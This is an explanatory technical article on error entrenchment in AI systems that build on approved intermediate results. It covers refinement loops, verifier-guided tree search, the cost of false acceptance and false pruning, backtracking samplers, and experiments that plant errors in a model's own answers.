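# How AI Systems Build on Approved Mistakes: Error Entrenchment in Iterative Refinement, Tree Search and Agents

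## How an approved mistake becomes a fixed premise

Error entrenchment occurs when an AI system that works in rounds keeps a wrong intermediate result. A language model (a program that writes by continuing text) produces a result, a check approves it, and later rounds build on it. If the check was wrong, later rounds can use the mistake as a premise even though they have the ability, or the evidence, to correct it. Researchers have described versions of this since at least 2023, under names such as "hallucination snowballing" and "premature commitment". Entrenchment is a separate problem from making mistakes, because a system can make few errors and still be bad at correcting them.

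Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace one such mistake in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, using the log of a research agent, a language model that searches the web and reads pages on its own. The agent had to identify a snooker match and give the total points scored in it. The clues covered both players' scoring runs, the year the loser turned professional and the month the referee gained international status. Early on, the agent proposed the 2021 UK Championship final, before checking it against all the clues. It collected frame scores for that match, called it a "strong candidate", and found that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016. This seemed to fit, but the clue was about the loser, and Zhao won that final. The agent also searched for details of the referee's career and found no matching date. It kept the same match to the end and failed the task.

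The generator is the model that produces or revises the work. The judge decides whether the work is good enough to keep, and it can be a second model, a trained scorer, a software test or, as in the snooker run, the generator itself. A commitment is an intermediate answer, claim, plan or strategy that later steps treat as settled, such as the choice of the 2021 final. Wang and colleagues count an idea as a commitment only once later reasoning takes it for granted, so typing a name into a search box is still exploration. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta, 2026) uses "premature commitment" only for early commitments that prevent useful revision.

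Across 2,790 agent runs, Wang and colleagues found errors in 2.9% of the segments spent searching and 60.5% of those spent deciding. Part of the gap arises because their labelling rules don't count a failed search or a tentative guess as an error. The gap is still consistent with the snooker log, where the agent searched mostly competently but for the wrong match.

A judge can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means passing work that is wrong or keeping a line of work that cannot succeed, as happened with the 2021 final. False rejection means failing work that is right or dropping a line that could have succeeded, as would have happened if the agent had found the correct match and discarded it. The effect of either error depends on what the system does with the verdict, which varies a lot between systems.

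### Three ways of building on earlier work

The simplest arrangement is the refinement loop, which repeatedly produces, judges and revises one piece of work. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, set out the standard form. One model plays every part:

1. The model writes a first draft, $y_0$, from the task $x$.
2. It reads the task and the current draft $y_t$ and writes feedback, $fb_t$.
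3. If the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or the rounds have run out, the loop stops and returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the model writes $y_{t+1}$ from the task and the whole history, $y_0, fb_0, \ldots, y_t, fb_t$, and goes back to step 2.

The model has every earlier draft in its context when it revises, but the judging step receives only the latest one. The model can change any part of the draft while the loop runs, which was at most four rounds in Madaan and colleagues' experiments. Once the judging step approves a draft, the loop ends and the whole draft becomes final.

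How easily a model approves its own mistakes depends on the task, as does whether self-refinement helps. On school mathematics problems, 94% of ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good", but its first drafts solved 74.8% of the problems. Even if every correct draft was approved, about 19 problems in 100 had a wrong answer that ChatGPT approved, or roughly three quarters of all the wrong answers.

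Tree search grows several partial solutions at once and uses scores to choose which to extend. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a language model scores its own partial solutions. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes possible first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4. It then rates each resulting position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search keeps the best five positions, drops the rest and repeats, for three steps in all. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) likens this to beam search, an older technique that carries a fixed number of candidates forward.

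*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes the general procedure. At each step, a judge scores $K$ candidates, and the search keeps the top $b$ and generates $K/b$ continuations from each. The judge is a process verifier, meaning that it scores unfinished solutions. With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, one of the paper's settings, the search permanently discards 56 partial solutions at every step. If the verifier ranks every workable candidate below the top eight, the search fails, however good the later steps are. This error is false pruning, the tree-search form of false rejection.

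Some tree searches can revisit an earlier choice. Yao and colleagues also tried a depth-first version on small crosswords. It followed the most promising line until the judge rated some remaining clue impossible to fill, then backtracked to an earlier point and continued differently. New words could not overwrite letters already on the board, so backtracking was the only way to remove a wrong word.

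A judge that improves a tree search's average results can still make particular problems unsolvable by pruning correct branches. In one search, GPT-4 acted as the judge and mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". With pruning switched off, the search reached the correct solution in 4 of 20 puzzles, including three that the pruned search had failed to solve, although results without pruning were generally worse.

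Long agent runs usually rely on a scaffold, the program around a model that supplies tools, memory, stages and checks. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes Open Deep Research, an open-source scaffold for writing research reports. A supervisor model works from a research brief and assigns parts of the investigation to researcher models. In the paper's configuration, up to three researchers work at a time, with at most five searches each. Every researcher receives the brief and the findings accumulated so far. The system writes the report from the accepted findings once the supervisor declares the research complete or ten rounds have passed.

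This scaffold keeps mostly conclusions. Abaskohi and colleagues retained at most three passages from each web page, so later researchers relied on findings without much of the material behind them. The supervisor is free to order a second look at an old finding, but the basic scaffold has no rollback procedure, which would withdraw a commitment together with the later work that depends on it.

### What holds a mistake in place

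Four different things can keep a mistake where it is, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

One reason an approved mistake becomes a fixed premise is that it remains in the text. A language model chooses each new word based on its prefix, the text already written, which includes its own earlier guesses. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 if 9677 is a prime number. It is prime, but GPT-4 answered no and then explained that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). Because the "no" came first, a coherent explanation had to support it. A related effect is anchoring, where an earlier answer influences later ones more than it should as evidence, because it is visible. Refinement loops are exposed to both effects because they put all the old drafts back into the prompt.

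Approval can also end the checking. In Self-Refine, approval is the stopping rule. In a scaffold, it mainly affects what the agent looks at next. Once the snooker agent had a strong candidate, it spent its searches on details of that match and none on whether it was the right match. Approval is also often weak evidence that a result is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten command-line agents that check their own results. Their checks passed about 90% of correct solutions and were right about 93% of the time when they reported an error. But many wrong solutions also passed, so a pass was much less informative than a reported error.

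Sometimes the right answer is no longer available to choose. That is the normal state of affairs in a tree search after pruning, but it can happen in an ordinary conversation. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, separate the record of a conversation from the assistant's working state, meaning its accumulated interpretation of what the user wants. In their example a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant stores the constraint as "before 6 p.m." If $\tilde{\ell}_j(x) = 1$ means that flight $x$ satisfies the $j$-th stored constraint, the flights still in play after turn $i$ are

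$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x : \tilde{\ell}_j(x) = 1 \text{ for all } j \le i\}.$$

Each new constraint can only shrink this set. Once the misread constraint has removed the right flight, every later proposal is wrong, and careful reasoning within the set cannot bring the flight back. The user's actual words are still in the transcript, but when the user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns only that something is wrong, not which stored constraint caused it. Starting over would remove the error, but also everything the assistant had understood correctly.

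Finally, later work comes to depend on the mistake, which makes it expensive to remove. Abaskohi and colleagues turn this into a number, a recovery cost that grows with $n$, the count of later claims, plans and draft passages resting on a commitment:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{n\,(c_{\text{ret}} + c_{\text{regen}})}{B}\right).$$

Here $c_{\text{ret}}$ is the cost of withdrawing one dependent item, $c_{\text{regen}}$ is the cost of redoing it, and $B$ is a recovery budget. The paper sets these to 1, 2 and 20, so the measure reaches its maximum at seven dependent items. These values are a design choice, but it is hard to dispute that the same correction takes more work in round ten than in round two.

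These causes tend to occur together, which can make an obvious repair fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. When an agent detected that it was stuck in a loop, it typically made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. No human checked the annotations, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, but the pattern fits a repair that changes the plan and not the premise.

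### Entrenchment or inability

A mistake may survive ten rounds because it is entrenched or because the model cannot do the task. A counterfactual test distinguishes the two cases by checking whether the same model would get the answer right without the commitment in its context. For the snooker run, this would mean giving the same model the clues and all the pages found so far, but not the choice of match. If it still picks the 2021 final, the commitment was not keeping the error in place.

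Zhang and colleagues ran an early form of this test. They took the false claims that models had made in support of wrong answers and put each claim to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For instance, GPT-4 had claimed that 13 is a factor of 9677, but denied it in a separate session. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of these claims.

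GPT-4 had no earlier answer to build on when it said that 9677 is not prime, so that first error looks like inability, at least when the model has to answer before working anything out. The false multiplication that followed came from its commitment to that answer, so one response can contain both kinds of error.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, made the test measurable for coding agents. They define the prefix value $V(h_t)$ as the probability that an agent succeeds if it resumes from the history $h_t$, everything it has done and seen up to step $t$, with its remaining budget of steps. To estimate it, they rebuild the state of the computer at that step, restart the agent from there many times and count the successes. At the start of a task, the prefix value is the agent's normal pass rate. In a failed run, it ends at zero. A sharp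 fall at the step where the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis suggests that this step caused the failure, even if the first visible error message comes much later. They also mark a point of no return, from which the value stays below 0.15 with 95% confidence at each point.

Shen and colleagues first set aside the tasks that their agent was largely unable to solve. They ran the agent eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. A failure on one of those 28 is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the agent had little chance of solving the task anyway. Shen and colleagues call a task "doomed" if its pass rate is 1/8 or lower.

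For the remaining tasks, a controller can compare continuing with starting afresh, given the same number of remaining steps. If a fresh start would succeed half the time and continuing only one time in ten, the work done so far has made success less likely. But a fall in prefix value does not prove that a wrong belief caused the damage, since the agent might have broken a file or used up its steps. Shen and colleagues reran some points with the full budget to separate out the effect of running out of steps. A fresh start also discards the good work along with the bad, so a cleaner test would remove only the commitment.

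When the test does point to entrenchment, the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the information available, which is called path dependence. Had the snooker agent checked the scoring runs first, it could have dropped the 2021 final before any later step relied on it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related point by comparing instructions given all at once with the same instructions revealed over several turns by a model playing the user. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 90% with the full instructions at once and 65% over several turns. To control for the effect of rewording, the study also gave the pieces together in a single list.

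Laban and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the models attempting full answers early and then relying too heavily on them. That is plausible, but the experiment also forced the models to respond before they had the facts, and long-winded replies may also have contributed. The models tested, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old by now. The result shows that the way information arrives matters, but not how much of the effect comes from committing to early answers.

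Several kinds of evidence help answer that question. Mathematical models estimate how a judge with given error rates affects a long process, and controlled experiments test causes directly by planting errors or hiding earlier answers. Records of agent runs and reports from working systems show what happens in practice. Trials of remedies show which mistakes go away when engineers remove one of the factors that make them persist.

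## Mathematical models of what a judge's mistakes cost

The simplest model of a system that builds on approved work is a chain of steps that must all be correct. Suppose a generator gets each step wrong 10% of the time. A judge passes every correct step but also 30% of the wrong ones, and the generator redoes any step the judge rejects.

Out of 100 attempts at a step, 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. The judge accepts all 90 correct attempts and 3 of the wrong ones, and sends the other 7 back. An accepted step is therefore wrong 3 times in 93, or 3.2% of the time. The probability that ten accepted steps are all correct is $(1 - 0.032)^{10}$, about 72%. Without a judge, it is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%.

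That is a large improvement for only about 7.5% more attempts, all from redone steps. But 28% of the ten-step chains still contain a mistake, and the judge has approved all of these mistakes, so anyone who treats approval as proof will look for the problem elsewhere. The benefit also shrinks as chains get longer, and at 50 steps only 19% of them are sound.

The model extends easily to a judge that rejects some correct work. If the generator's error rate is $e$, the judge's false acceptance rate is $f$ and its false rejection rate is $r$, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

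$$q = \frac{e f}{e f + (1-e)(1-r)}.$$

With a false rejection rate $r$ of 20%, this share rises from 3.2% to 4.0%, the chance that the ten-step chain is sound falls from 72% to 66%, and the generator needs a third more attempts. False rejections therefore mostly add time here. Halving the false acceptance rate to 15%, with no false rejections, would raise the chance of a sound chain from 72% to 85%.

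Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a more general version of this. Their generator writes a correct next step with probability at least $\alpha$ whenever the earlier steps are correct, so on its own it may complete a correct $L$-step solution with probability only $\alpha^L$. Filtering repeated attempts at each step through a well-trained judge can make a fully correct solution very likely, even when $\alpha$ is small. The rate of wrong solutions then depends on the judge's false acceptances. They explain that the system builds on an accepted error, whereas it can usually recover from rejecting a correct step by trying again.

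Under their definition, a judge decides whether the latest step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. If they aren't, the judge may output anything, so one false acceptance voids the guarantee for the rest of the solution. A judge that is flawless by this standard can approve ten valid inferences from a false premise, and those approvals are no evidence that the premise is true.

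A correct step can also be useless. The guarantee requires every correct partial solution to have a workable next step. Balcan and colleagues say this condition fits best when the judge checks for progress as well as logic. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a beam search guided only by the correctness of individual steps. The search kept expanding a recurrence through valid steps and never reached the primality and divisibility argument that the problem needed.

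Forbidding a judge from ever accepting a wrong step can greatly increase the total number of mistakes it makes while learning from corrections. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that knows only that the right judge is one of $n$ candidates. If it may make both false acceptances and false rejections, it never needs to make more than about $\log_2 n$ mistakes, which is ten for 1,024 candidates. If it may never accept a wrong step, there are cases where it can make 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps. Allowing a single false acceptance in that same worst case reduces the total to one.

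### Checking the same step again

Checking everything several times can reduce false acceptance. If each check independently misses a given error 20% of the time, five checks all miss it with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%.

Suppose another judge also misses 20% of errors on a single check, but it can never detect one error in ten, and on each check it misses one in nine of the rest at random. After five checks, almost none of the random misses remain, but the judge still misses 10% of errors, over 300 times as many as the independent judge.

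A test that checks each error only once could not tell these two judges apart. Checking a set of known errors twice would, because the independent judge misses 4% of them both times and the other misses 11%. It is worth knowing which kind of judge is in use before relying on repeated checks, as one working pipeline, covered later, does by requiring five passes. In the ten-step chain, a judge that catches all errors except the tenth it can never see leaves about 1.1% of accepted steps wrong. The whole chain is then sound about 90% of the time, and repeating the check cannot improve that.

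Extra checks also reject more good work. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, 23% of correct steps will fail at least one.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves two theorems about search that contrast fresh errors with fixed ones. In its model, a search moves between partial solutions and can return to any it has already seen. The judge estimates how many more steps the best possible search would need from each partial solution. When the noise in these estimates is fresh each time, the search can score the same partial solution repeatedly and average out the noise. The total work then grows only polynomially with the length of the best possible search.

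Fixed errors can be far worse, even when they are small. Azarmehr and colleagues construct a tree of partial solutions in which every score is within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the truth. But near the root, right and wrong branches at the same depth get identical scores, and scores further down do not reveal an early wrong turn. If the tree is $10d$ levels deep and each point has $\Delta$ neighbours, the search has to generate roughly $\Delta^{\varepsilon d}$ partial solutions. With ten neighbours, a depth of 1,000 and scores within 10% of the truth, that is around ten billion partial solutions, compared with 10,000 if the scores were perfect.

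The proof assumes the most harmful possible arrangement of errors, which a trained judge is unlikely to produce. But it shows that accuracy to within 10% guarantees very little by itself, because the pattern of the errors also matters.

### Which verdicts the system can take back

In the chain, false acceptance did more harm than false rejection. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, find the reverse in a search that can backtrack.

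Their main test problem is 3-SAT, in which the solver has to set 50 variables to true or false to satisfy about 200 conditions. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has that value. Every test problem had at least one solution. The search sets variables one by one. At each position, a judge decides whether a solution is still possible, and if it decides not, the search abandons that position permanently.

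Consider one path to a solution, with $M$ points along it where the judge could wrongly end it. If the false pruning rate is $a$ at each point, the path survives with probability

$$(1-a)^M.$$

The paths in the experiment had about 20 such points. At a 5% false pruning rate, a path would survive 36% of the time, and at 20%, about 1%.

To measure the effect, Phua and colleagues used an exact solver as the judge and deliberately flipped some of its verdicts. In one set of runs they turned "still possible" into "dead end", which is false pruning, and in another they did the opposite, which is false acceptance. (The paper calls false pruning a "false positive", because its judge is looking for dead ends.)

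| Share of verdicts flipped | Survival of one path, by the formula | Problems solved with false pruning | Problems solved with false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 1% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | under 0.001% | 0% | 100% |

The search solved a much larger share of problems than the formula predicted because the formula accounts for only one path to a solution. Many problems have other solutions, or other routes to the same one, and the search fails only when the judge has cut them all. The formula is therefore a lower bound on the share of problems solved. With $R$ independent paths, the chance of success would be $1 - (1 - (1-a)^M)^R$, and a curve of this form fits the measurements closely. Real paths share their early decisions, so $R$ is best treated as a fitted parameter rather than a count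 of separate paths.

The bound also assumes the same false pruning rate at every point. Uneven rates with the same average give a single path a lower chance of surviving. For example, an average of 5% over 20 points could mean that the judge always prunes at one point and never at the other 19. The path then has no chance of surviving, although the formula gives 36%. Trained scorers probably make more mistakes at some points than at others. The formula also assumes that the route to a position doesn't affect how it is judged, but a test covered later found that some models judge the same position differently after different histories.

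Longer solutions need a more accurate judge. For a correct path to survive half the time, the false pruning rate can be at most 3.4% with 20 pruning decisions and 0.7% with 100.

By contrast, the wasted work from false acceptances adds up instead of multiplying. When the judge accepts a hopeless branch, the search explores it, finds nothing and backtracks. Phua and colleagues prove that the waste is at most the total size of the hopeless branches if the judge never prunes wrongly, the search is exhaustive and the budget is unlimited.

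Those conditions are generous, and so was the use of random flips, because after a false acceptance the search would get another verdict one step further down and another chance to catch the dead end. A judge that consistently missed a whole class of dead ends would not provide that chance. The same paper shows how much work late detection can create. A search that backtracked only after a contradiction appeared solved 50.8% of problems, averaging 518 backtracks per solved problem. With exact early verdicts, it solved all of them and averaged 1.9. Phua and colleagues attribute the difference in problems solved to false pruning, but with a limited budget, hundreds of wasted backtracks could cause failures too.

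Balcan and colleagues consider false acceptance the more harmful mistake, while Phua and colleagues consider it nearly harmless. Both are right about the systems they model. In the chain, a rejected step gets another try but an accepted step is final. The 3-SAT search can abandon an accepted position later, but it cannot restore one it has pruned. A mistake does more harm when the system cannot revisit it. An ordinary beam search is vulnerable to both mistakes, since it cannot restore what it has pruned or undo an earlier step in the candidates it keeps.

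An example from Azarmehr and colleagues shows how much backtracking helps a search. Each step has an even chance of moving forward or falling into a permanent dead end. A search that can return to its last good position needs 40 steps on average to move forward 20 times. Without backtracking, only about one attempt in a million moves forward 20 times without hitting a dead end.

Being able to backtrack helps only if something prompts the search to do it. In 3-SAT, a contradiction eventually exposes every dead end, and a complete assignment is trivial to check, so no false acceptance along the way can make a wrong final answer look right. The research agent that settled on the wrong snooker final was free to reconsider, but nothing forced it to notice the contradiction, and it had no exact test for the finished answer. The 100% column in the table is therefore no reassurance about a system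 like that.

Azarmehr and colleagues also point out that a search can get stuck even if it backtracks. If its scores are inexact and it always works from the position it currently rates best, it can commit early to an overrated position and keep exploring only the positions below it. Their practical version therefore sometimes returns to other positions it has seen. With GPT-4, it solved 81% of 100 Game of 24 problems, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts. It had two runs at each problem but still used less text in total.

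### When small scoring errors add up

Many process verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, typically an estimate of how well the generator will do from the current point. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a search using these scores can go wrong even when every score is exactly right.

In their example, a generator writes a string of random zeros and ones, such as one 20 digits long. Any string starting with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string starting with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Strings starting with 0 therefore earn 1/1,024 on average, half as much as strings starting with 1. A beam search with up to 512 candidates has dropped every string starting with 0 by the halfway point, so it ends up with a reward of 1/512. Sampling strings in proportion to their probability times their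 reward would earn at least 1/3 on average. The judge's scores were correct, but they measure the generator's average reward from a given start, and the search used them as if they measured the best possible reward.

That sampling approach is easy to carry out when the judge's scores are exact. At each step, the sampler picks the next piece of text with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the judge's score, and it never backtracks. This method runs into problems when the scores are slightly wrong.

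Suppose the generator writes strings of $H$ letters, choosing a, b or c at random each time, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The aim is to sample valid strings fairly, so a and b should each appear about half the time. The true value of a partial string of length $h$ without a c is $(2/3)^{H-h}$, the chance that the remaining letters avoid c as well. Now let the judge score every partial string correctly, except that it overrates those ending in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The sampler then picks a with probability

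$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, this is 52.4% instead of 50%. That means about two extra a's in a string of 100 letters, well within the normal variation of about five, but 238 extra in a string of 10,000, where the normal variation is only about 50. The longer strings can almost always be told apart from fair samples, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. The number of extra a's grows in proportion to $H$ and the normal variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$, so any fixed error becomes detectable if the output is long enough.

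Every string in this example is still valid, so the judge's mistakes harm fairness but not correctness. In a second example, which is closer to the way agents go wrong, the judge's score is always one step late, so it reflects the quality of the output before the latest choice. This score doesn't help a sampler that only moves forward. But it does show whether the previous choice was good, which would help a method that could go back and change it.

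Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a method, called VGB. It wanders through the tree of partial outputs at random, sometimes adding a piece and sometimes removing the last one. Write $y$ for the current partial output, $\hat V(y)$ for its score and $\pi(a \mid y)$ for the generator's probability of writing $a$ next. The possible moves have these weights:

- removing the last piece: $\hat V(y)$
- adding the piece $a$: $\pi(a \mid y)\,\hat V(y, a)$

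VGB picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. The version in the proofs also stays in place half the time, for technical reasons. With exact scores, the weights for adding sum to the weight for removing, so in the middle of the tree the walk is as likely to go back as forward.

The letters example shows why this helps. Relative to the true value, the weights for adding a letter sum to 1.05, because the judge overrates one of the two useful options by 10%. If the current string ends in b, the weight for going back is 1, so the walk goes back 48.8% of the time. If it ends in a, the inflated score raises the weight for going back to 1.1, and the walk goes back 51.2% of the time. The judge's error makes the walk add the letter a too often but also remove it too often, and these effects cancel exactly in the long run.

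The main theorem assumes that the judge scores finished outputs exactly and that its score for every partial output is within a fixed factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. VGB can then sample finished outputs as close to fairly as desired, with no loss of accuracy as the outputs get longer, but longer outputs take more time. The number of moves in the walk grows roughly with $H^2$, and the walk may stop at a finished output only about once in $H$ attempts, so the total grows with $H^3$. For an output of 100 pieces, that is on the order of a million moves before counting constants.

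The second assumption excludes the worst mistakes a judge can make. A judge that gives a workable partial output a score of zero is off by an infinite factor, and so is one that gives any positive score to a hopeless partial output. The theorem therefore covers only judges whose scores are too high or too low by a limited factor.

A second theorem doesn't assume that the final judge is exact and assumes only that scoring errors are limited on average, but its guarantee is much weaker. With 100 pieces, errors of about 10% and a failure allowance of 10%, VGB might produce a typical good output 58,000 times less often than it should. This is still better than the one-way sampler, whose shortfall can grow exponentially with length.

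The average in that theorem has to be over good outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a judge that is accurate on almost everything the generator writes but useless for finding good answers. In a 40-digit version, every good answer starts with 20 zeros, which the generator writes about once in a million tries. The judge scores everything else perfectly, but its scores give no information about how those rare strings should continue. Averaged over the generator's output, its error is about one part in a million. Yet without some other source of information, no method can reliably find the right ending. Tests on ordinary samples from the generator could miss this flaw completely.

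Rohatgi and colleagues trained the judges in their experiments, so the errors were real. The clearest test used a small language model trained to complete strings of matching brackets. The researchers gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. With the trained judge, the one-way sampler got 58.0% right in 17 steps, and VGB got 93.2% right in an average of 393 steps.

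That large gain takes 23 times as many steps. A simpler method, which generates eight candidates for each symbol and keeps the one with the highest score, was slightly more accurate, getting 97.5% right in 136 steps. But it produced only 18 different correct answers in 3,000 attempts, compared with 137 for VGB. With an exact final check, one could also rerun the one-way sampler until it succeeded, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB therefore has the strongest advantage when variety matters or when there is no reliable final check.

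On a task of writing tests for Python code, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than the one-way sampler did, but the two performed about equally on the other measures. In a related experiment, VGB lost its accuracy advantage when the judge received only the model's internal state at the latest word instead of an average over all the words so far. Backtracking seems to help only if the judge can still detect earlier mistakes.

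*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous outputs, which the generator makes by gradually removing noise. Here, going back means adding some noise again. In a test that varied only the judge's error, the method reached similar accuracy at every error level but needed more rounds when the judge was worse. Several other methods stayed skewed when the judge's error was large, including one that also added and removed noise repeatedly, so the rule for when to go back mattered too.

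### Blind spots that judge and generator share

All of these models take error rates as given, and most assume that errors occur at random. Suppose instead that, in the ten-step chain, the generator always gets nine steps right and always gets the tenth wrong because of a misconception. Its average error rate is still 10%. If the judge still passes 30% of wrong steps, the generator will redo the tenth step until a wrong version passes, which takes about three tries on average. The finished chain is then always wrong, whereas random errors at the same average rates gave a 72% chance of a correct chain.

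Redoing rejected work is harmful here, because each new attempt is another chance for the same mistake to get past the judge. If the judge always rejected the mistake, the loop would get stuck at that step, which would at least show where the problem was. The guarantee from Balcan and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires a reasonable chance of a correct next step at every point.

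The situation is worse if the judge shares the generator's misconception, which can easily happen when one model does both jobs. The judge then accepts the wrong step on the first try and on every later check. Its average false acceptance rate doesn't reveal this problem, because the outcome depends on how often the judge accepts the particular mistakes this generator makes.

A judge can mislead a generator that would have been right without it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* gives an example about guide words, the words printed at the top of a dictionary page. The most common answer among independent attempts was right, but the judge gave higher scores to attempts that confused guide words with words of related meaning. Both judge-guided methods in the example therefore chose the wrong answer.

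The mathematical models also leave out how an accepted mistake affects the generator's later output. The chain calculation assumes a 10% error rate at every step, whatever came before. But a language model generates each step from its earlier output, so a mistake at step three can make a mistake at step four more likely, or it can lead to a contradiction that the model then corrects. The calculation is too optimistic in the first case and too pessimistic in the second, and we can't tell from the algebra which is more common.

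## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own work

Researchers can plant a mistake to find out how it affects later work. They take the opening of a model's answer, make a step wrong, and let the model continue as if it had written the whole opening itself. They then compare the result with a control, such as the same problem without the error, or the same error in someone else's words. This tests whether one mistake makes the next more likely or prompts a correction, which the algebra left open. Because the researchers choose the error, they can also check separately whether the model can fix it.

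### The same error from the user and from the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds, "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply begins with "The answer is 3." The two versions differ only in the hidden markers that show whose turn it is. In Tsui's example, a model corrected the user at some length but let its own reply stand.

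The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder ones. For the school problems, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a correct solution. The harder problems use real mistakes by language models, though not necessarily by the model under test. One of the harder problems is to count the ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 Independent can sit around a circular table if members of each party sit together. The planted solution uses 60 instead of 120 for the number of ways to order the Democrats, repeats the mistake for the Republicans, and gets 7,200 instead of 28,800.

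Tsui's measure of the "blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

On the school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was the user's and 65.5% when the error was its own. Its blind spot there is $1 - 0.655/0.974$, or about 33%. Its average blind spot across the three sets of problems was 41.4%. Tsui also tested 14 open models, released in 2024 and 2025, that answered without reasoning at length first. Four had a reasoning mode, which Tsui switched off. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

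Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of its own, even though it obviously knew the answers. This is probably because "The answer is 3." is already a complete reply, so the natural continuation is to stop. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn and has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where the turn ends, so the result is about the model's role in the conversation and not strictly about authorship.

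The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can make a weak model look as if its main problem is failing to use what it knows. Llama 3.1 8B solved 2.0% of the harder problems when the error was its own and 18.1% when it was the user's, which gives a blind spot of 89%. But the model failed on more than four fifths of the problems even when the error was the user's.

### Why one word can start a correction

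Tsui's explanation is that most models rarely see corrections during training. In five collections of ordinary example answers, the median answer contained no words like "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, the median counts of such words were 30 and 170. People who write example answers tend to leave out their false starts, so a model trained on those answers gets little practice at noticing an error halfway through.

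To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics. After an error of its own, it solved 36.3% of the school problems, up from 1.9%. A little of the fall in the blind spot came from the retrained model doing worse with the user's errors, where it solved 55.6% compared with 65.2% before. Models that others had trained more extensively to reason had small blind spots, and in some cases did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's.

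Adding the single word "Wait" after the error also had a large effect, and it needs no training. In Tsui's test, it cut the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% and raised their average accuracy on the school problems from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was the user's. "But" and "However" had smaller benefits. This is good evidence that the models could already fix these errors. It doesn't show that adding "Wait" everywhere is a good idea, because every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct step.

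Tsui also intervened inside two small models, recording the average difference in internal activity between the two versions of the test and then subtracting it while each model processed its own error. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the model's activity in that direction, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to trigger a correction.

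### What happens with errors the models really made

A smaller test in the same paper qualifies the headline figure. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

The contrast is clearest in Qwen 2.5 7B, which reached the right answer in 89.5% of the school problems when a planted error was in the user's message. With its own natural errors from one collection, it did so in 6.4% of cases, or 12.5% after Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems. These models have a lot of unused ability to recover from planted errors but, on this evidence, much less to recover from natural ones, and most of the natural errors they failed to fix may have been beyond their ability.

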